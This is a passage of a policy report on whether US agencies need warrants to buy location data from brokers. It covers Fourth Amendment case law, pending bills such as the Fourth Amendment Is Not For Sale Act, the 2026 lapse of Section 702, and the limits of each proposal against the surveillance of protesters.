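Congress can restrict purchases even if the Constitution allows them. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records directly to an agency, but a broker that isn't itself a communications provider can resell those records to the agency.

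The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute in New York, explains that Congress did not address digital data brokers in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 because they barely existed then. It describes the result as data "laundered through a middleman". Many apps may not need a broker to sell data to an agency. A weather app, for example, does not carry messages between people, so the Act may not cover it.

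FBI Director Kash Patel may therefore be right that the bureau's purchases comply with this Act, but complying with the Act does not make them constitutional. The police in *Carpenter* had used a procedure that the same Act allowed, and the Court still ruled that they needed a warrant.

### Why courts rarely hear these cases

People can't challenge a purchase they don't know about. Criminal defendants are in the best position to object because they can ask a judge to exclude evidence. But they first have to find out that a location search led the police to them.

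An arson investigation by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) shows another way a case can end without a ruling. Investigators used Webloc to find phones near a defence contractor's offices at the time of the fire. According to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026), both the prosecutor and the judge were seriously uncomfortable with advertising data obtained without a warrant. The ATF then got a court order for bulk records from cell towers instead. This probably helped the people in the Webloc data, but it meant that no court had to decide whether the Webloc search was legal.

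People whom the government never charges have to sue to challenge the purchase of their location data. To sue, they need standing, which means showing that they have suffered or are about to suffer a specific injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a law authorizing surveillance of foreigners abroad because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. A protester who suspects that an agency bought their location data has the same difficulty.

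A defendant cannot object on other people's behalf. The geofence in *Chatrie* included a church, but Alito noted that Chatrie could not rely on the privacy of other people there. If police search the location data of everyone at a rally to find one vandal, he may be the only person who ever learns of the search, and he can defend only his own rights.

Even a successful challenge takes years. The Supreme Court's decision came seven years after the robbery in Midlothian. *The Clocks Are Striking Thirteen*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the courts cannot stop purchases from brokers and that Congress must pass new privacy laws to do so.

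### Agency practice around the time of *Chatrie*

The ATF told lawmakers on 18 June 2026, 11 days before the *Chatrie* ruling, that its director had decided to end its contract for Webloc. It also promised to check its other contracts for advertising data. The bureau had run 341 Webloc searches: 222 for numbered cases, 64 related to violent crime and 55 for training and demonstrations. The decision followed questions from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, which suggests that members of Congress can sometimes change an agency's practice faster than a court can.

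Purchases elsewhere seem to have continued. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) wrote that the government was buying access to location data in bulk, and in November Sherman still described many agencies as customers of data brokers. Neither source shows whether agencies' lawyers changed their advice after the ruling.

If courts required a warrant, police could still act without one in an emergency, an exception Kagan expressly preserved. But an agency would be very unlikely to get a warrant for a continuous feed of a whole city, because it would lack probable cause for most of the people the feed covered.

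The effect on searches of protests would depend on what the lower courts require for a geofence warrant. Among the possibilities Laperruque and Ringrose describe, a strict rule would require probable cause that everyone inside the boundary committed the crime, which would rule out most such warrants. A looser rule, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing, would let police include people who were probably witnesses. Under that rule, one broken window at a march might justify a warrant for a list of everyone nearby.

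### Whether combining lawful records is a search

A warrant requirement for phone location data would not apply if an agency lawfully obtained someone's public posts, bank records and some license-plate scans, then asked a model to infer their politics from them. The agency would need a warrant only if courts treated combining the records or inferring something from them as a separate search.

The "mosaic" argument is the main reason to think that buying location data might require a warrant. Anyone on the street can see a person enter a clinic or a political party's office, so a police officer may look too. But nobody expects a stranger to see every such visit over a month and write them all down. The full list also reveals things that no single visit does, such as an illness or a political commitment. According to this argument, compiling the list can invade privacy even if recording any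 one visit would not.

The argument gained support in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for 28 days. The Court decided the case by holding that attaching the tracker was a trespass. But five justices thought that long-term tracking invaded the driver's privacy, even though each trip was on public roads. One of them, Justice Alito, wrote that society had expected police not to record a car's every movement for a very long period, and that they mostly "simply could not". Language models remove a similar practical limit on compiling profiles from written records.

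The main criticism is that the argument sets no clear threshold. A detective who combines a receipt and a bus ticket is not conducting a search, but it is hard to say how many more records would make it one. In *Chatrie*, Kagan raised the same problem with the government's claim that police could take a few hours of location data freely. She asked whether the limit would be two hours or six days, how often it would reset, and whether it would apply separately to state and federal investigators.

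*Chatrie* both helps and hurts the mosaic argument. The Court protected even short periods of phone location data, so people no longer need the argument for those records, at least when police compel a company to provide them. But the majority also said that Fourth Amendment protection does not begin only when an intrusion "goes too far", which makes it harder to argue that unprotected bank records and posts become protected once an agency has combined enough of them.

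How much an agency could combine depends on which records have protection of their own, and much of this is unsettled.

| Record | Does the government need a warrant to compel a company to provide it? |
|---|---|
| Phone locations | Generally yes, after *Chatrie* |
| Bank records | No, under *Miller* |
| Online purchases and search history | Disputed: Alito says no, but *Chatrie*'s reasoning about ordinary phone use may apply |
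| Number-plate scans | Unsettled, because they show only movements on public roads |

A court could also ask whether an inference is itself a search. In *Carpenter*, the government argued that the phone records were too imprecise to place Carpenter at the robberies without further deduction. The Court replied that it had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". The government therefore can't excuse an improper search by saying that it had to deduce the rest, but this doesn't make it a search to draw a conclusion from lawfully obtained records.

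There is some precedent for judging a search of stored data separately from its collection. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York considered communications the government had already collected under a foreign intelligence law, and held that searching them for a particular person had to be reasonable in its own right. That case involved the contents of private messages, which have much stronger protection than shopping records, so it supports the mosaic argument only by analogy.

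The approach in *Hasbajrami* suggests a way around the threshold problem. A court wouldn't have to count records if it treated one specific act as the search, such as looking up a named person in a database that joins several kinds of private record. Police would then know in advance when they needed a warrant. But the rule would also cover many harmless look-ups, and it might miss a model that flags people without anyone entering a name.

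### The First Amendment and lists of supporters

Protesters may have a separate argument under the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to associate for political purposes. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state had ordered the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list. The Supreme Court ruled for the organisation because members identified in the past had lost their jobs and faced threats, and disclosure would probably discourage membership.

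An agency can use phone locations to compile a similar list without the organisation's involvement. The phones at a group's weekly meetings give it a rough membership list, and the phones at a rally give it a list of likely supporters. Kagan mentioned a protest march and a political rally as places where police could use location data to see who was there.

This argument avoids some of the difficulties under the Fourth Amendment. A court would ask how much the government's action discourages people from associating and whether the government has a good enough reason for it, so the third-party doctrine would matter less. The argument could also apply if an agency identified supporters from public posts, which wouldn't require a warrant.

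But *NAACP v. Alabama* also involved a legal demand, which the organisation knew about and could refuse. Someone whose location data an agency has secretly bought has no chance to refuse. They would also have to show a more specific injury than the plaintiffs did in *Laird v. Tatum*, which challenged Army surveillance. Evidence that an agency had used a list to deny someone a visa or question them at the border would make the case much stronger.

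## Laws and bills that limit purchase or sale

The courts may take years to decide whether buying location data requires a warrant, but Congress could settle the question by passing a law. It could stop agencies from buying the data, stop companies from selling it, or control what agencies do with data they already have. Members of Congress have mostly tried to stop agencies from buying it, but as of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of their bills.

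### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

The *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed on 17 April 2024, is the bill that has come closest to becoming law. It would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from paying private companies for people's locations, the contents of their communications, and the customer records of communications and cloud companies. It would protect Americans everywhere and anyone else in the United States, including the immigrants whom ICE has tracked.

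Agencies could still get the data with a court order, but a judge would have to apply the same standard to a broker as to a phone or internet company. After *Chatrie*, that would generally mean requiring a warrant for phone locations.

The bill answers several of the arguments and practices that have let agencies buy data without a warrant.

| Argument or practice | Rule in the 2024 bill |
|---|---|
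| The agency only licenses a search tool | Access and licensing fees count as payment |
| The data has no names | The ban covers data that could identify someone when combined with other information |
| The data has passed through several brokers | The ban applies whichever company first collected it |
| Another agency bought the data | Agencies outside law enforcement and intelligence may not pass bought records to those inside |
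| A weather app is not a communications company | The ban covers locations that any private company collects from a device |

It also has four exemptions:

- posts that people have voluntarily made public on social media or similar services;
- public government records and information from widely distributed media;
- data for a background check, if the person consents in writing and the agency later destroys the data;
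- scans from number-plate readers, whether public or private.

The exemption for number plates could allow an agency to identify protesters. The agency could use scans from the streets around a campaign group's office to list the cars that are there every Tuesday evening, then get the owners' names from vehicle registers.

The next table applies the bill to purchases that journalists, researchers or the agencies themselves have documented.

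| Purchase | Would the 2024 bill have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| ICE's Webloc licences | Yes, for phones in the United States |
| Local police purchases from Fog Data Science | Yes |
| The NSA's netflow records of communications within the United States | Probably |
| The DIA's worldwide phone locations | Yes, unless the supplier first removed Americans' phones |
| The FBI's licences for Babel Street's social media platform | Mostly not, because public posts are exempt |
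| CBP's number-plate scans | No |
| The Tangles licence that DHS used for its Portland dossiers | Probably not, if the tool used only public posts |

The DIA's purchase shows how strict the ban is, because the ban makes no exception for a foreign dataset that includes a few American phones. A supplier can't reliably tell which phones in Paris belong to American tourists, so the ban, read literally, could stop an intelligence agency from buying almost any large foreign dataset. The bill's drafters seem to have expected some violations, because the bill requires the Attorney General to write procedures limiting what agencies keep when they obtain data unlawfully.

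### Gaps in the 2024 bill

The ban applies only when an agency gives something of value for the data. Datastream gave reporters 3.6 billion German locations as a free preview, and a broker could offer an agency a similar sample. But a vendor couldn't get around the ban by adding free location data to a paid contract, because the definition includes data an agency receives along with a paid service.

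The bill does not require agencies to delete data they bought before it took effect. Its limits on keeping data apply only to data obtained in breach of the ban. An agency with three years of location data could therefore keep searching it for people who attended past protests, though the data would become less useful as people moved house and replaced their phones.

The main penalty is that no court or government body could accept the data, or anything investigators learned from it, as evidence. This would deter an agency that wants to prosecute or deport someone much more than one that wants to watch a movement or frighten its members, which may never need to present evidence.

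### The narrower bills of 2026

The Senate never took up the 2024 House bill on its own. Eddington writes that Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, tried to add the bill's ban to a surveillance law that the Senate was renewing that April, but the Senate rejected his amendment.

In March 2026, a group of Democrats and Republicans introduced a much longer bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). It includes a ban on purchases that keeps the old bill's name, but the section's heading refers only to "Federal law enforcement". A separate section restricts intelligence agencies' acquisition of Americans' data. Under another, the bill's changes to the Electronic Communications Privacy Act apply only to federal agencies.

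The bill summarized in *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) includes protections that the 2024 bill lacked. Federal law enforcement would need a warrant to get people's browsing data, search and chatbot records, and data from their cars. Chatbot records could reveal more about someone's politics than their movements do, because people ask chatbots about what they believe and plan.

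The bill also has a section on how people can show injury when they sue over surveillance. This could help people who face the same standing problem as the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. The section covers surveillance under foreign intelligence law or executive authority, so it might not help someone whose location data a police department bought.

Leaving out state and local agencies may make the bill easier to pass, but it leaves a way around the ban. The 2024 bill defines "third party" to exclude government bodies. If a federal ban used the same definition and did not also restrict sharing by local police, a sheriff could search Webloc for the phones at a rally and give the list to ICE, which would not have bought anything from a third party.

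Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican who sponsored the 2024 bill, proposed another version as an amendment in April 2026. Its purchase ban also names only federal law enforcement agencies (House Rules Committee, 2026). In *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans’ Data* (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026), he argued that phones are now "extensions of our homes" and deserve the same constitutional protection.

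The ban did better in the House Appropriations Committee, which voted 32 to 25 on 13 May to add similar language to a major funding bill, according to Demand Progress' *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026). Four Republicans and 28 Democrats voted for it. The measure had not closed the gap by November, when privacy groups were still asking Congress to do so.

### The lapse of Section 702

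Supporters of a purchase ban have repeatedly tried to attach it to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. It doesn't concern data purchases, but it expires unless Congress renews it. Because the government strongly wants it renewed, supporters can demand the ban in return.

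Neither a ban nor a renewal was enacted in 2026. The House passed a renewal bill in late April, with 42 Democrats voting for it and 22 Republicans against, according to a critic quoted by Common Dreams. The changes listed in Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) concerned searches of messages the government had already collected. The critic complained that agencies could still exploit the "data broker loophole".

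The Senate did not agree to the House bill, and on 30 April Congress extended the law only until 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). A procedural vote on a further extension failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House also rejected an extension on 11 June. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blames the impasse on Republican leaders' refusal to allow floor votes on meaningful reforms.

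Section 702 then lapsed for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008. The lapse did not restrict purchases or immediately stop collection under Section 702. Existing court orders let the agencies continue collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

The fight resumed after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Some members want to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, warned that "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits until 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

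In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition of privacy groups asks congressional leaders to keep the renewal of FISA Section 702 out of the defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that Section 702 had not been restored and that, as of 18 November, it was undecided whether the defence bill would include it.

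Himes and Wyden want different outcomes, so their agreement that reform is now more likely is fairly good evidence that it is. But a new majority may not be enough to enact a ban. President Trump wants Section 702 renewed and could veto a renewal that also banned purchases, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. The reformers' best chance is probably that he would accept a ban to get the renewal. If Congress renews Section 702 in December without a ban, the reformers will lose that bargaining power until it next expires. The current bills will expire when this Congress ends in January, so members would have to reintroduce them.

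### Limits on sellers

Restricting sales can protect people from more than their own government, because it also keeps the data from stalkers, employers and foreign intelligence services.

The FTC has restricted individual companies. If its proposed settlement with Mobilewalla had applied in 2020, it would have stopped the company from selling a list of phones that were at the George Floyd protests. But a settlement binds only the company that agrees to it, and a customer can look for another broker with similar data.

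A rule about sensitive places is also harder to apply to protests than to clinics or churches. A church has a fixed address, so a broker can delete every location recorded there. A march may occupy an ordinary street for two hours, and the broker would have to find out when and where it took place. Even if the broker deleted every location recorded at the march, the data might still show the same phones at planning meetings and on coaches to the march.

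A ban on selling precise locations to anyone would not depend on a list of sensitive places, and it could make organisers harder to identify. In the earlier example, 500 of the 5,000 phones at a protest belong to organisers. Suppose brokers may sell only rough positions, so a search also picks up 35,000 phones in nearby shops and offices. A model that finds 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 5% of other people would then flag 450 organisers and 1,975 others, and its precision would fall from 67% to 19%.

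The protection becomes much weaker if the group protests twice in different parts of the city. Suppose 400 of the organisers and 2,100 of the other protesters are at both events, but only 700 of the bystanders are near both. If the agency searched for phones that appear in both areas, the same model would correctly flag 360 organisers and wrongly flag 140 other people. Its precision would be 72%, higher than with precise location data from one protest. Rough positions would still make it harder to trace the phones to their owners' homes, but a broker's list of names and advertising IDs could identify the owners.

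A right to make brokers delete one's data would mainly help the people who used it. An organiser might request deletion while most of the crowd did not. The organiser's apps could also send new locations to a broker the next day, so a single deletion would not last unless the broker had to keep deleting. Deletion would not remove copies that agencies had already bought.

Exceptions could make any of these rules ineffective against government surveillance. If a broker may still sell to police or intelligence agencies, the state can buy a protester's data even when a stalker can't. A ban that covers only hostile foreign governments would also leave American agencies free to buy.

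### Rules for searching data an agency already has

Limits on purchases and sales cannot help people whose data an agency already holds, so the rules on searching that data matter more for them. The Government Surveillance Reform Act contains the most detailed model for such rules, which applies to messages collected under Section 702.

Under these rules, federal employees would generally need a warrant or a similar court order to look at the results of a search for Americans or for people in the United States. There are exceptions for consent, defence against cyberattacks and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The rules cover private messages and any other information that would require a warrant if the government demanded it.

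Three details of the definition would be useful for bought data:

- A search counts if a significant purpose is to find information about protected people, even if nobody enters a name. A request for every phone at a rally in Chicago would therefore count.
- It counts whether a person or software carries it out, so an agency couldn't avoid the rule by giving the job to an AI agent.
- Searching a smaller set of saved results also counts. CBP, for example, kept results after it stopped collecting location data.

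These rules apply only to information collected under Section 702, so they would not cover an ICE officer's search in Webloc. Another section of the bill is meant to protect against warrantless searches of information that intelligence agencies collect outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it does not address ordinary policing.

The House's April renewal bill was weaker. It would have required federal law enforcement to get a lawyer's approval before targeted searches for Americans and to send ODNI a written justification for each search. According to Michigan Public, people who misused the tool could have faced up to five years in prison. The written justifications would have made the DHS inspector general's audit of location searches easier. But the approving lawyers would still have worked for the government, and the bill would not have required approval from anyone outside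 it.

There is some evidence that approval rules reduce searches. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law in 2024, but the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to those procedures. In 2025 the number rose by about a third, to 7,413, which ODNI called a slight increase.

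A count like this is a safeguard because it lets outsiders see when searches increase. No comparable figures exist for federal police searches of bought data. Sherman wants federal law enforcement to inventory its purchases, among other things. Such an inventory would have revealed that ICE resumed buying data in 2025, but not whether officers searched the data for protesters. Finding that out would require a count of searches by purpose and an auditor who could check the stated purposes against the logs.

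### The missing limit on inference

None of these proposals would directly prohibit an agency from inferring someone's politics or religion from data it obtained lawfully. The 2024 bill does not mention analysis, and the sponsors' summary of the 2026 bill lists no ban on such inferences. An agency could therefore obey either purchase ban and still use a language model to guess the politics of everyone who posted publicly about a strike. OpenAI's contract terms with the Pentagon go further in one respect, because they restrict the use of bought data as well as its purchase.

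The 2024 bill may also let an agency buy an inference without the data behind it. A broker could use phone locations to compile an audience segment called "likely protest organisers", much like the segments Gravy Analytics offered. The bill defines location information as information that reveals where a person or device is, which a label such as "organiser" does not do. A court might still treat the label as a customer record or as information collected from a phone, though the broker would argue that it had produced the label itself. Congress could settle the point by extending the ban to anything a company derives from protected records.

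A general ban on political inference would be difficult to write. If the law prohibited predicting people's beliefs, an agency could instead predict their behaviour, such as who was likely to block a road, and might get nearly the same list. A ban on listing or scoring identifiable people because of their lawful political activity would be harder to evade, though agencies could still dispute why someone was on a list.

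Such a ban would also need an exception for real threats. Police who learn that someone plans to shoot at a rally may have to study that person's political posts. A court order based on evidence about that person would let them do this without letting them score the whole crowd. A judge could require the police to record their instructions to the model so that an auditor could review them later.

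### The case against a purchase ban

Some of the strongest opposition has come from sheriffs. When Davidson proposed adding a ban to the 2024 renewal of Section 702, a letter to Congress on their behalf warned that the ban would "kneecap law enforcement" and help drug cartels, according to the technology site techyes. The letter said that sheriffs would track the vote and count members who opposed the amendment as friends. Data brokers also appeared to be joining the opposition.

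The sheriffs' concern about losing leads has some basis. In Tucson, phone locations led police from a series of thefts to a suspect they might not have found otherwise. Under the 2024 bill, police could still have asked a judge to order a broker to search the area around each theft. Robbers in cases like *Chatrie* leave similar evidence, so some of these requests would probably succeed. Investigators could no longer run searches without good evidence that a crime has taken place, and some of those searches may also produce useful leads.

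The 2024 bill has no emergency exception for purchases. A broker could still give police the location of a kidnapped child's phone for free, and the existing emergency rule for phone companies would still apply. But an explicit exception would be safer, because a vendor with a paid police contract might not know whether free help was legal.

European intelligence services complain that foreign rivals could still buy the data, and this complaint would apply to any law that restricts only American buyers. But the 2024 bill would still let US agencies buy data about foreigners abroad, provided the file contained no data about Americans. An agency that wanted to know how exposed its own staff were might be able to use the bill's exemption for background checks, if the staff consented and a vendor searched only for them.

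Warrants also take time and money. ICE ran more than 16,000 location searches in two years. If officers and lawyers had spent four hours on a warrant application for each, the total would have been 64,000 hours, or about 18 people working full-time for those two years. That is a modest amount of work for an agency that plans to pay for 142 more intelligence analysts. ICE would probably make far fewer searches if it needed warrants, because judges would refuse many of them. How much that mattered would depend on how many of the 16,000 searches had been useful, which ICE has not published.

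### Whether an agency could still list a protest's organisers

Many protest organisers put their names on event pages, speak to reporters and apply for permits, so an agency can list them without buying data. A purchase ban would mainly protect people who help organise a protest but avoid saying so in public.

In the earlier example, the city has 1,000 organisers, and with bought location data the better model finds 450 of them among the phones at a protest. Suppose a ban leaves the agency with only public posts, and 2,000 people post about the protest, 200 of them organisers. A model with the same error rates would flag 180 organisers and 90 other people. Its precision would still be 67%, but it would find 270 fewer organisers.

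The table applies the same test to each kind of limit.

| Limit | Could the agency still list likely organisers? |
|---|---|
| The 2024 purchase ban | Yes, from public posts, number-plate scans and data it already has, but it would miss many who avoid publicity |
| A ban on federal purchases only | Yes, and local police could still buy phone locations |
| A ban on selling data from protests | Yes, from phones at meetings and from brokers outside the ban |
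| A ban on selling precise locations | Less reliably after one protest, but often after several |
| A right to delete data | Yes, except for organisers whose data brokers had deleted in time |
| A warrant for searching phone locations | Usually not from location data, unless a crime at the protest justified a search of the crowd |
| A ban on listing people for lawful political activity | Not legally, whatever the source of the data |
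| Search logs and public inventories | Yes, but an auditor could find out |

Only the ban on political lists would make such a list illegal regardless of where the data came from, and none of the purchase bills includes such a ban. It would be the hardest measure to enforce without the logs, because an agency can compile a list from public posts on its own computers. A purchase ban is easier to check because brokers issue invoices.
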